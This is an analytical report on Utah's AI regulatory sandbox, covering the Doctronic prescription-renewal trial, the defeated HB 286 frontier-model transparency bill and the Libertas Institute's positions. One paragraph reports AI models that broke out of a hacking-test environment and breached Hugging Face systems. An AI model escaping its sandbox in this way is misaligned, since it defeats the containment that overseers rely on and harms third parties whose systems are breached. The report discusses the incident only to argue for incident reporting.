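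In March 2026, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the Doctronic trial. They objected to automatic renewal of medicines that can have side effects or interact with other drugs, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, said he and his colleagues had first learned of the programme from news reports in January and were told "no, you don’t have a say in it".

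The office had the consent the law requires, because the director of the Division of Professional Licensing had signed. But that signature is no substitute for the judgement of practising doctors. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic had presented the trial as a chance for the medical board to learn and promised to share its performance results with the board, so it is hard to see why nobody told the board in October.

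A good reply to the medical objection is that doctors often renew long-term prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The chatbot should therefore be compared with a busy doctor clearing a queue of requests, who may ask fewer questions than it does. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, another doctor quoted by ABC News, isn't opposed to AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

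Doctronic's evidence before launch fell well short of that. Its proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. The study, whose authors included Doctronic's chief executive and one of its founders, tested the AI on urgent care, not renewals.

The office now calls its exchange with the board "a feature of the arrangement rather than a problem". In 2026 the board set up an AI working group that comments on proposals, and the office also consults an advisory network and outside clinicians. These are useful reforms, but the working group did not exist when the state approved Doctronic. The acne trial also starts under stricter rules. Two doctors must approve each prescription before it goes out, and that check can be relaxed only after the AI reaches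 at least 95 per cent agreement with no missed safety stops.

### Who checks the company's numbers

Most of Utah's information about Doctronic comes from the company itself, which counts the renewals, reports the complaints and rates the seriousness of its own disagreements with doctors. Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who falls ill may go to a hospital where no one knows about the trial.

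The office has responded by arranging for outsiders to validate the reported data. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported a wider role for these evaluators in October 2026, and the office says they will also vet new proposals. In the acne and physical therapy trials, companies must report a severe injury or system failure within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to reviewing every case. This requirement partly restores the reporting duty that HB 320 repealed. But an evaluator who sees only the company's records will miss the same hospital visit. Linking participants' records to hospital and pharmacy data, with their consent, would be a better check.

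Staffing is a related weakness. ABC News reported in July that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the renewal programme. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Call for Reviewers* (2026) sought health care professionals to help assess proposals. Boyd had earlier said that free advice from willing experts saved the state money. But if all 40 waiting proposals reached the extended stage, reviewers would have roughly 800 to 2,000 pages to read, on top of a monthly meeting with every company already in the programme. Volunteers can help judge proposals, but it is less clear that they can supervise a growing number of live trials.

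### What Utah cannot waive

Utah can relax only its own rules. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some AI that affects treatment, and some experts told ABC News that Doctronic was doing something the agency regulates. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

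The summary of Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal laws both bar AI from handling prescriptions, and suggests that Utah waived "those requirements". Utah cannot waive federal law, and the contract expressly leaves it in force. The summary adds that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's position therefore depends partly on federal restraint, which Utah doesn't control. The AI office correctly says that its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but this means they don't protect a company if the FDA decides to intervene.

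### Praise that came before the results

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published a favourable assessment, *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*, in March 2026. It praised Utah for giving an agency broad power to waive rules, which made it harder for established interests to block each reform. It also noted that waivers for single companies invite favouritism, a familiar objection to the universal sandbox, and that negotiating them one at a time is slow. It proposed moving towards waivers for any product that meets a set performance standard.

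That proposal is sensible, and Legion's numerical thresholds are a step towards it. But the essay appeared about three months into Doctronic's trial and cites no results. It calls all 192 drugs "low-risk", though the list included blood thinners and the heart drug that the office later removed. The people the state bypassed also included the medical board, whose members may have professional interests to defend but know a good deal about prescribing.

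State officials declared success even sooner. Cox and Busse wrote in June 2025 that the first year suggested Utah did not have to choose between innovation and safety, when the programme had two known agreements and no published outcomes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 2026) called Utah the first state to "safely evaluate autonomous AI" for renewals, at a time when doctors were approving every renewal. The office's later progress note is more careful and deserves more weight.

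Libertas has made no known comment on the Doctronic, ElizaChat or other AI trials, and neither the foundation's essay nor the AI office's answers to the public mention Libertas. This is only weak evidence that it has stayed out of the debate, because it may well have written about the trials in its own publications.

### A law that may come out of the trials

No trial in the AI sandbox is known to have led to a permanent change in the law. The office lists five recent laws it supported, on subjects from chatbots to deepfakes, but does not trace any of them to a company's trial. HB 452, the mental health chatbot law, passed less than four months after ElizaChat signed, which left little time for the trial to influence it.

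The first such law could come in 2027. On 24 November 2026 the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published a draft bill on clinical AI, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the bill, whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider, and no mitigation agreement could waive that liability. The article treats Doctronic's trial as still running, so the office has presumably extended it beyond its original October end date.

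The draft also defines "meaningful review" as a licensed professional judging each output for the particular patient before it takes effect. Checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them afterwards, would not count, yet Doctronic's later phases depend on those two methods. Any system without meaningful review could operate only under a mitigation agreement. Unless the final bill changes the three-year limit on those agreements, a company whose AI performed well throughout would still have to return to having a doctor review every prescription when its agreement ended.

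## What does Libertas want from AI regulation, and how far has Utah's model spread?

Libertas wants AI law to address actual harms and leave companies room to experiment. It opposes making developers document and publish their risks in advance. It explained this position most clearly in 2026, when it opposed HB 286, a Utah bill on the most powerful AI models. Utah's AI sandbox has become a template for other states, but Libertas is not among the groups known to have promoted it there.

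### What HB 286 asked of the largest developers

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman, introduced HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, in the Utah Legislature in January 2026. Most of the bill's duties applied to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that had used at least 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model and had, together with their affiliates, at least $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

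Each of these companies would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. A risk was catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill covered models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A company would also have needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, it would have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments.

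The company would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to Utah's AI office, and 24 hours to alert the police or another public safety agency if a critical incident threatened imminent death or serious injury. It would have had to send the office a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models it was using internally. Employees would have had an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and a whistleblower who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

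On 27 January, a House committee replaced the introduced bill with a substitute and endorsed the substitute 8 to 0, with two members absent, as its chair, Hawkins (2026), reported to the speaker. The substitute kept the main duties but put fines in a new account for enforcing the law. Under the introduced version, they went to the state's General Fund, according to the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026). The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286 (Buff)* (2026) put the expected yearly cost at $105,000, down from $208,000.

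### Libertas's case against the bill

Libertas's statement is known from a repost that Sean Urwin added on 10 February to an online copy of the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). WritingPartners' *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a page on the same site, lists Libertas as opposed and the Utah PTA and Parents United as supporters. The two pages are not independent sources, but the statement's reasoning closely matches what Libertas has written about other technology bills.

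Libertas objected that HB 286 "compels public narratives about internal risk judgments". This is accurate, because although the bill let companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, they still had to publish summaries of their assessments. Fiefia answered that the state would not touch development or "micromanage" algorithms, and that companies would only have to tell the public how they planned to keep people safe (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). Model Republic, a newsletter that supported the bill, added that companies would then have to keep to the plan.

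Supporters did not address the fact that this last duty would make it safer for a company to promise little, since it could be fined for falling short of its promises. The bill limited this problem by requiring a public safety plan to cover ten subjects "in detail", including the use of outside assessors, but it set no minimum standard for any of them. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applied only to the ban on misleading the public, so it did not excuse a company for breaking its own plan.

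Libertas also called the bill's triggers vague, citing "material modification" and "severe emotional distress". The complaint about "material modification" is weak because the bill mainly used that phrase for changes to a company's own plan, which the company would know it had made. New risk summaries depended instead on whether a model had been "substantially modified", and each company's plan had to explain how it would decide that.

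The complaint about emotional distress is much better. The bill did not define the term. Its test was whether a chatbot's behaviour towards a minor would count as intentionally or recklessly causing severe distress if a human did the same. Courts are used to applying such a test to people, but a chatbot with millions of users would produce many borderline conversations, and the company would have 15 days to report each incident it discovered. Naming the forbidden behaviour, as Fiefia did in another bill, HB 438, would have been clearer. HB 438 would have banned companion chatbots from promoting suicide, self-harm or sexual behaviour to minors. It passed the House 68 to 1 but failed in the Senate by 12 votes to 15, according to PRIA's *H.B. 438* (2026). Libertas has no known position on it.

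Libertas predicted that unclear rules and severe penalties would lead companies to do more than the law required. It expected them to delay useful updates, filter anything controversial, restrict minors or leave Utah. The penalties were less severe than this suggests, because a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered, although repeated violations could add up. HB 286 also did not prohibit any particular output. California already had a similar transparency law, as Axios' *Scoop* pointed out, so the companies would have had to do some of the work anyway.

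The prediction about minors is more plausible. A company could avoid the child protection duties by making its chatbot unlikely to attract children, most obviously by checking users' ages. Some parents would welcome age checks, but they would cut off teenagers who use chatbots for schoolwork, which was one of Libertas's concerns.

### What Libertas would have instead

Libertas asked for standards that were "outcome based, technology neutral, and workable in the real world", but did not offer a draft. The phrase seems to mean rules that apply to a harm whatever tool causes it, much like the part of SB 149 that stops a business from blaming its chatbot for deceiving a customer.

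Outcome-based rules work reasonably well for ordinary consumer harms, where someone can complain, sue and recover money, but badly for an event that kills more than 50 people. No fine or lawsuit undoes the deaths, and the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. HB 286 was not technology neutral, but its computing threshold was there to spare the start-ups that Libertas usually wants to protect. Outcome-based rules also depend on somebody knowing the outcomes. The incident reports in HB 286 would have supplied some of that information, and Libertas accepts similar reporting in the universal sandbox, where a company agrees to it in return for a waiver.

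Other free-market advocates disagreed with Libertas. Haskins, a vice president of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, defended HB 286 as a restrained measure in *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* and argued that conservatives should not confuse "limited government" with "no rules for the biggest players".

### Could a voluntary sandbox do the job?

Libertas's statement did not name the AI sandbox, but its praise for Utah's "room to experiment and learn" probably refers to it. Renae Cowley argued in a column that the Utah Legislature's HB 286 could wait, and called the AI office's programme "exactly what we need more of". She also represents companies with interests in such bills.

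The sandbox gives companies relief from state rules, and a developer that needs no relief has no reason to apply. Utah has few rules on training a model or testing it internally, so it has little to waive. A mitigation agreement covers one company's use of a product in Utah, such as renewing prescriptions. It can make that use safer, but the state cannot learn from it whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, an article on the bill's defeat, describes the sandbox's benefit as a record that a company acted in good faith under state guidance, and such a record primarily protects the company.

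An incident in July 2026 illustrates the gap. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house, the models broke out of their test environment and breached some systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning platform, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not need a waiver from Utah to run that test, so the sandbox would not have covered it. HB 286, which would have taken effect on 6 May, might have required a report because it covered a loss of control that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", though OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach met that definition. OpenAI told the public and European regulators anyway, but a reporting law matters most when a company would prefer not to disclose an incident.

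Publishing a plan, as HB 286 would have required, does not make a model safe. Utah's AI office, which was already recruiting volunteers to review health proposals, would also have had to interpret quarterly reports from the largest AI companies. Still, the sandbox and HB 286 address different problems, and Utah could have had both.

### The White House steps in

On 12 February the White House sent a memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader who had sponsored SB 149. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, 2026), is a single sentence that calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without giving reasons. A source told Axios that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without suggesting any changes that would make it acceptable. The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that the administration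 opposed the bill even though it was framed around child safety.

The House paused the bill on 5 February, a week before the memo, but the private pressure may have begun by then. House Speaker Mike Schultz later said he understood some of the administration's concerns, particularly about states legislating on national security. Cabrera reported that ParentsRISE!, an online safety campaign group, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders that HB 286 was "the bare minimum". The House still sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 3 March and killed it for the session on 6 March by striking its enacting clause, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

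Libertas got the result it wanted, but there is no evidence that the institute caused it. Neither Axios nor Cabrera mentions Libertas, and both focus on the White House. Urwin reposted Libertas's statement two days before the memo, so the institute reached its position independently.

Governor Cox has since asked Congress for much of what HB 286 contained. In an appeal on 14 September 2026, he called for mandatory reporting of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns and independent evaluations of advanced models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He also wanted to stop the sale of necessary components to China, but said he was not asking for a moratorium on AI development. Libertas is not known to have responded. Its objections to vague triggers and published risk judgments could also apply to a federal law, depending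 on the wording.

### Strict rules for the state, few for companies

In its positions on social media and surveillance, Libertas consistently distrusts laws that make private companies collect information or restrict speech, but readily supports laws that restrict the government's own use of technology.

The Libertas Institute's *SB 152* opposed a bill that would have made social media companies store children's birth dates and their parents' addresses. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mike McKell, later became the Senate sponsor of HB 286. In its 2024 tracker, the institute opposed three more bills because they required age checks or would push companies to adopt them. It argued that such checks threatened privacy and probably violated the First Amendment, and it preferred better parental controls. In September 2024, a federal judge agreed with the free speech argument, at least provisionally,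 and blocked Utah's new age-verification law because the state had not shown a compelling interest that justified it, Biometric Update reported. The case was before a federal appeals court in 2025, according to the Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Woodhull Joins Brief Opposing Social Media Age Verification And Content Moderation*.

One of the three bills, HB 464, would have let people sue social media companies that had teenage users. Libertas opposed it, arguing that legal liability would force companies to verify ages. So although Libertas later called for outcome-based rules, it does not accept every law that relies on lawsuits instead of advance paperwork. It is unclear what liability for AI harms to children it would support.

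Libertas has been much more willing to support rules on government use of technology. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Proposal seeks to create oversight of government surveillance and tech in Utah* (2020) reported Libertas's plan for a Privacy Protection Act. After helping to pass a 2019 law requiring warrants for digital data, Libertas backed limits on police searches for every device in a given area (Libertas Institute, *HB 57*). It also supported a ban on networks of government surveillance cameras (Libertas Institute, *SB 250*) and limits on police use of DNA databases and search-engine records. Iglesias (2024), a Libertas staff member, welcomed another surveillance law, SB 231, and warned against giving the government "a free pass".

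A ban on a camera network before anyone has misused it is a precautionary rule, the kind of regulation Libertas criticised in HB 286. Libertas could reply that the state can arrest people and that citizens cannot opt out of being watched, whereas nobody has to use a chatbot. That distinction is good for most products but fails for catastrophic risks, because the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model that contributed to it.

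### No known position on federal preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, puts Libertas's principles in conflict. A federal ban on state AI laws would stop bills like HB 286, but it would also take power from the states. In 2024, Libertas supported SB 57, which set out a process for Utah to refuse to help enforce federal laws. That is a separate issue from preemption, because a state can refuse to help enforce federal laws and still have its own laws overridden. Libertas has no documented position on preempting state AI laws or on a moratorium on them.

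Utah's Republican politicians have been much clearer. In 2025 House Republican leaders and other legislators signed a letter against a proposed federal moratorium, arguing that it would undermine state sovereignty and Utah's AI programme, FOX 13 News reported. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to PYMNTS. Twelve Utah Republicans later opposed a preemption clause in a defence bill, Kiowa County Press reported. None of this can be attributed to Libertas.

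### Sandboxes outside Utah

Libertas has worked openly to spread general sandboxes. On AI sandboxes there is no comparable record.

| Measure | Kind | Did it pass? | Libertas's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky HB 264 | Universal sandbox | Yes | Says it helped |
| Missouri's sandbox (2024) | Universal sandbox | Yes | Not documented |
| Kansas proposal (2025) | General sandbox | Unclear | Testified in both chambers |
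| ALEC's model act | AI office and sandbox | Template, not a law | None known |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | AI law with a sandbox | Yes | None known |
| SANDBOX Act (2025) | Federal AI sandbox | Not known to have passed | None known |

Kentucky is the best documented case of Libertas helping another state. It already had an insurance sandbox from 2019, and HB 264 extended the idea to every industry, under the attorney general's office. In *Kentucky Goes All-In on Sandboxes*, Empey called the state branch of the National Federation of Independent Business "instrumental" in passing the bill and said Libertas had also helped, but did not say how. This modest claim is easier to believe than a larger one, but it comes from Libertas alone.

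The number of sandboxes is a poor measure of success. Empey (2025) told a Kansas House committee in February 2025 that the fifteen states with sandboxes had attracted about thirty participants. In March, Empey (2025) told the Senate that there were about forty, or fewer than three per state. He explained that many of the programmes were new. Utah's universal sandbox also had few participants, though it was not new.

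### A model act without the consumer rules

The AI sandbox has spread as a legal template mostly through ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model bills. ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* copies much of SB 149, including the learning laboratory, the twelve-month agreements with one extension, and the lenient test that benefits "may outweigh" risks. It also keeps the duty to report harm immediately, which Utah repealed in 2026. As in Utah, the relevant agencies must sign each agreement.

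ALEC's model act moves the AI office to the attorney general and has it list existing state laws that affect AI, to find those that impede it. The programme would end after a year unless the legislature renewed it. The act leaves out the duty to tell customers they are dealing with AI and the rule against blaming the AI for a violation. A state that adopted only the model act would get Utah's waivers without the consumer protections Utah passed with them.

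The model act also limits the office to looking for gaps in the law where harm is "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable". This standard is close to Libertas's preference for rules about real harms, and it would probably exclude most of the catastrophic risks in HB 286. But the act does not mention Libertas, and many free-market groups hold the same view, so the similarity does not prove a connection.

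In testimony on AI legislation in Texas, the conservative campaign group Americans for Prosperity (2025) promoted Utah's AI programme by name, calling its learning laboratory and sandbox part of "a more compelling path forward". Texas then enacted HB 149, which includes an AI sandbox but also adds restrictions on some uses of AI. While it was still a bill, Texas Policy Research's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* criticised it for its "big government footprint". Americans for Prosperity's later guide for legislators, *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026), links to ALEC's separate model acts for universal and industry sandboxes. It also recommends an Idaho bill that would bar state and local laws that disrupt the development or use of AI, which goes well beyond waiving rules one company at a time.

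### A sandbox for federal rules

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. *Putting Our AI Regulations to the Test* (Loesel, 2025) says the act would let developers test and deploy AI products under modified or waived regulations. According to Alliance for the Future's *Pass the SANDBOX Act, Embrace the Framework*, the White House science office would run the programme, and waivers would last two years at a time. Unlike Utah's agreements, these waivers would apply to federal rules. That could matter to a company such as Doctronic, whose prescription service has Utah's permission but no protection from the FDA.

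Chris Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute in Utah, said the bill reflected his state's influence on the national debate, PYMNTS reported. Utah's example may well have helped, but Carvao (2025) traced the idea to Britain and Europe, which had sandboxes before Utah did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, objected that any national framework should be at least as strong as the states' own rules. A programme of waivers cannot meet that standard by itself, since it only relaxes existing rules.
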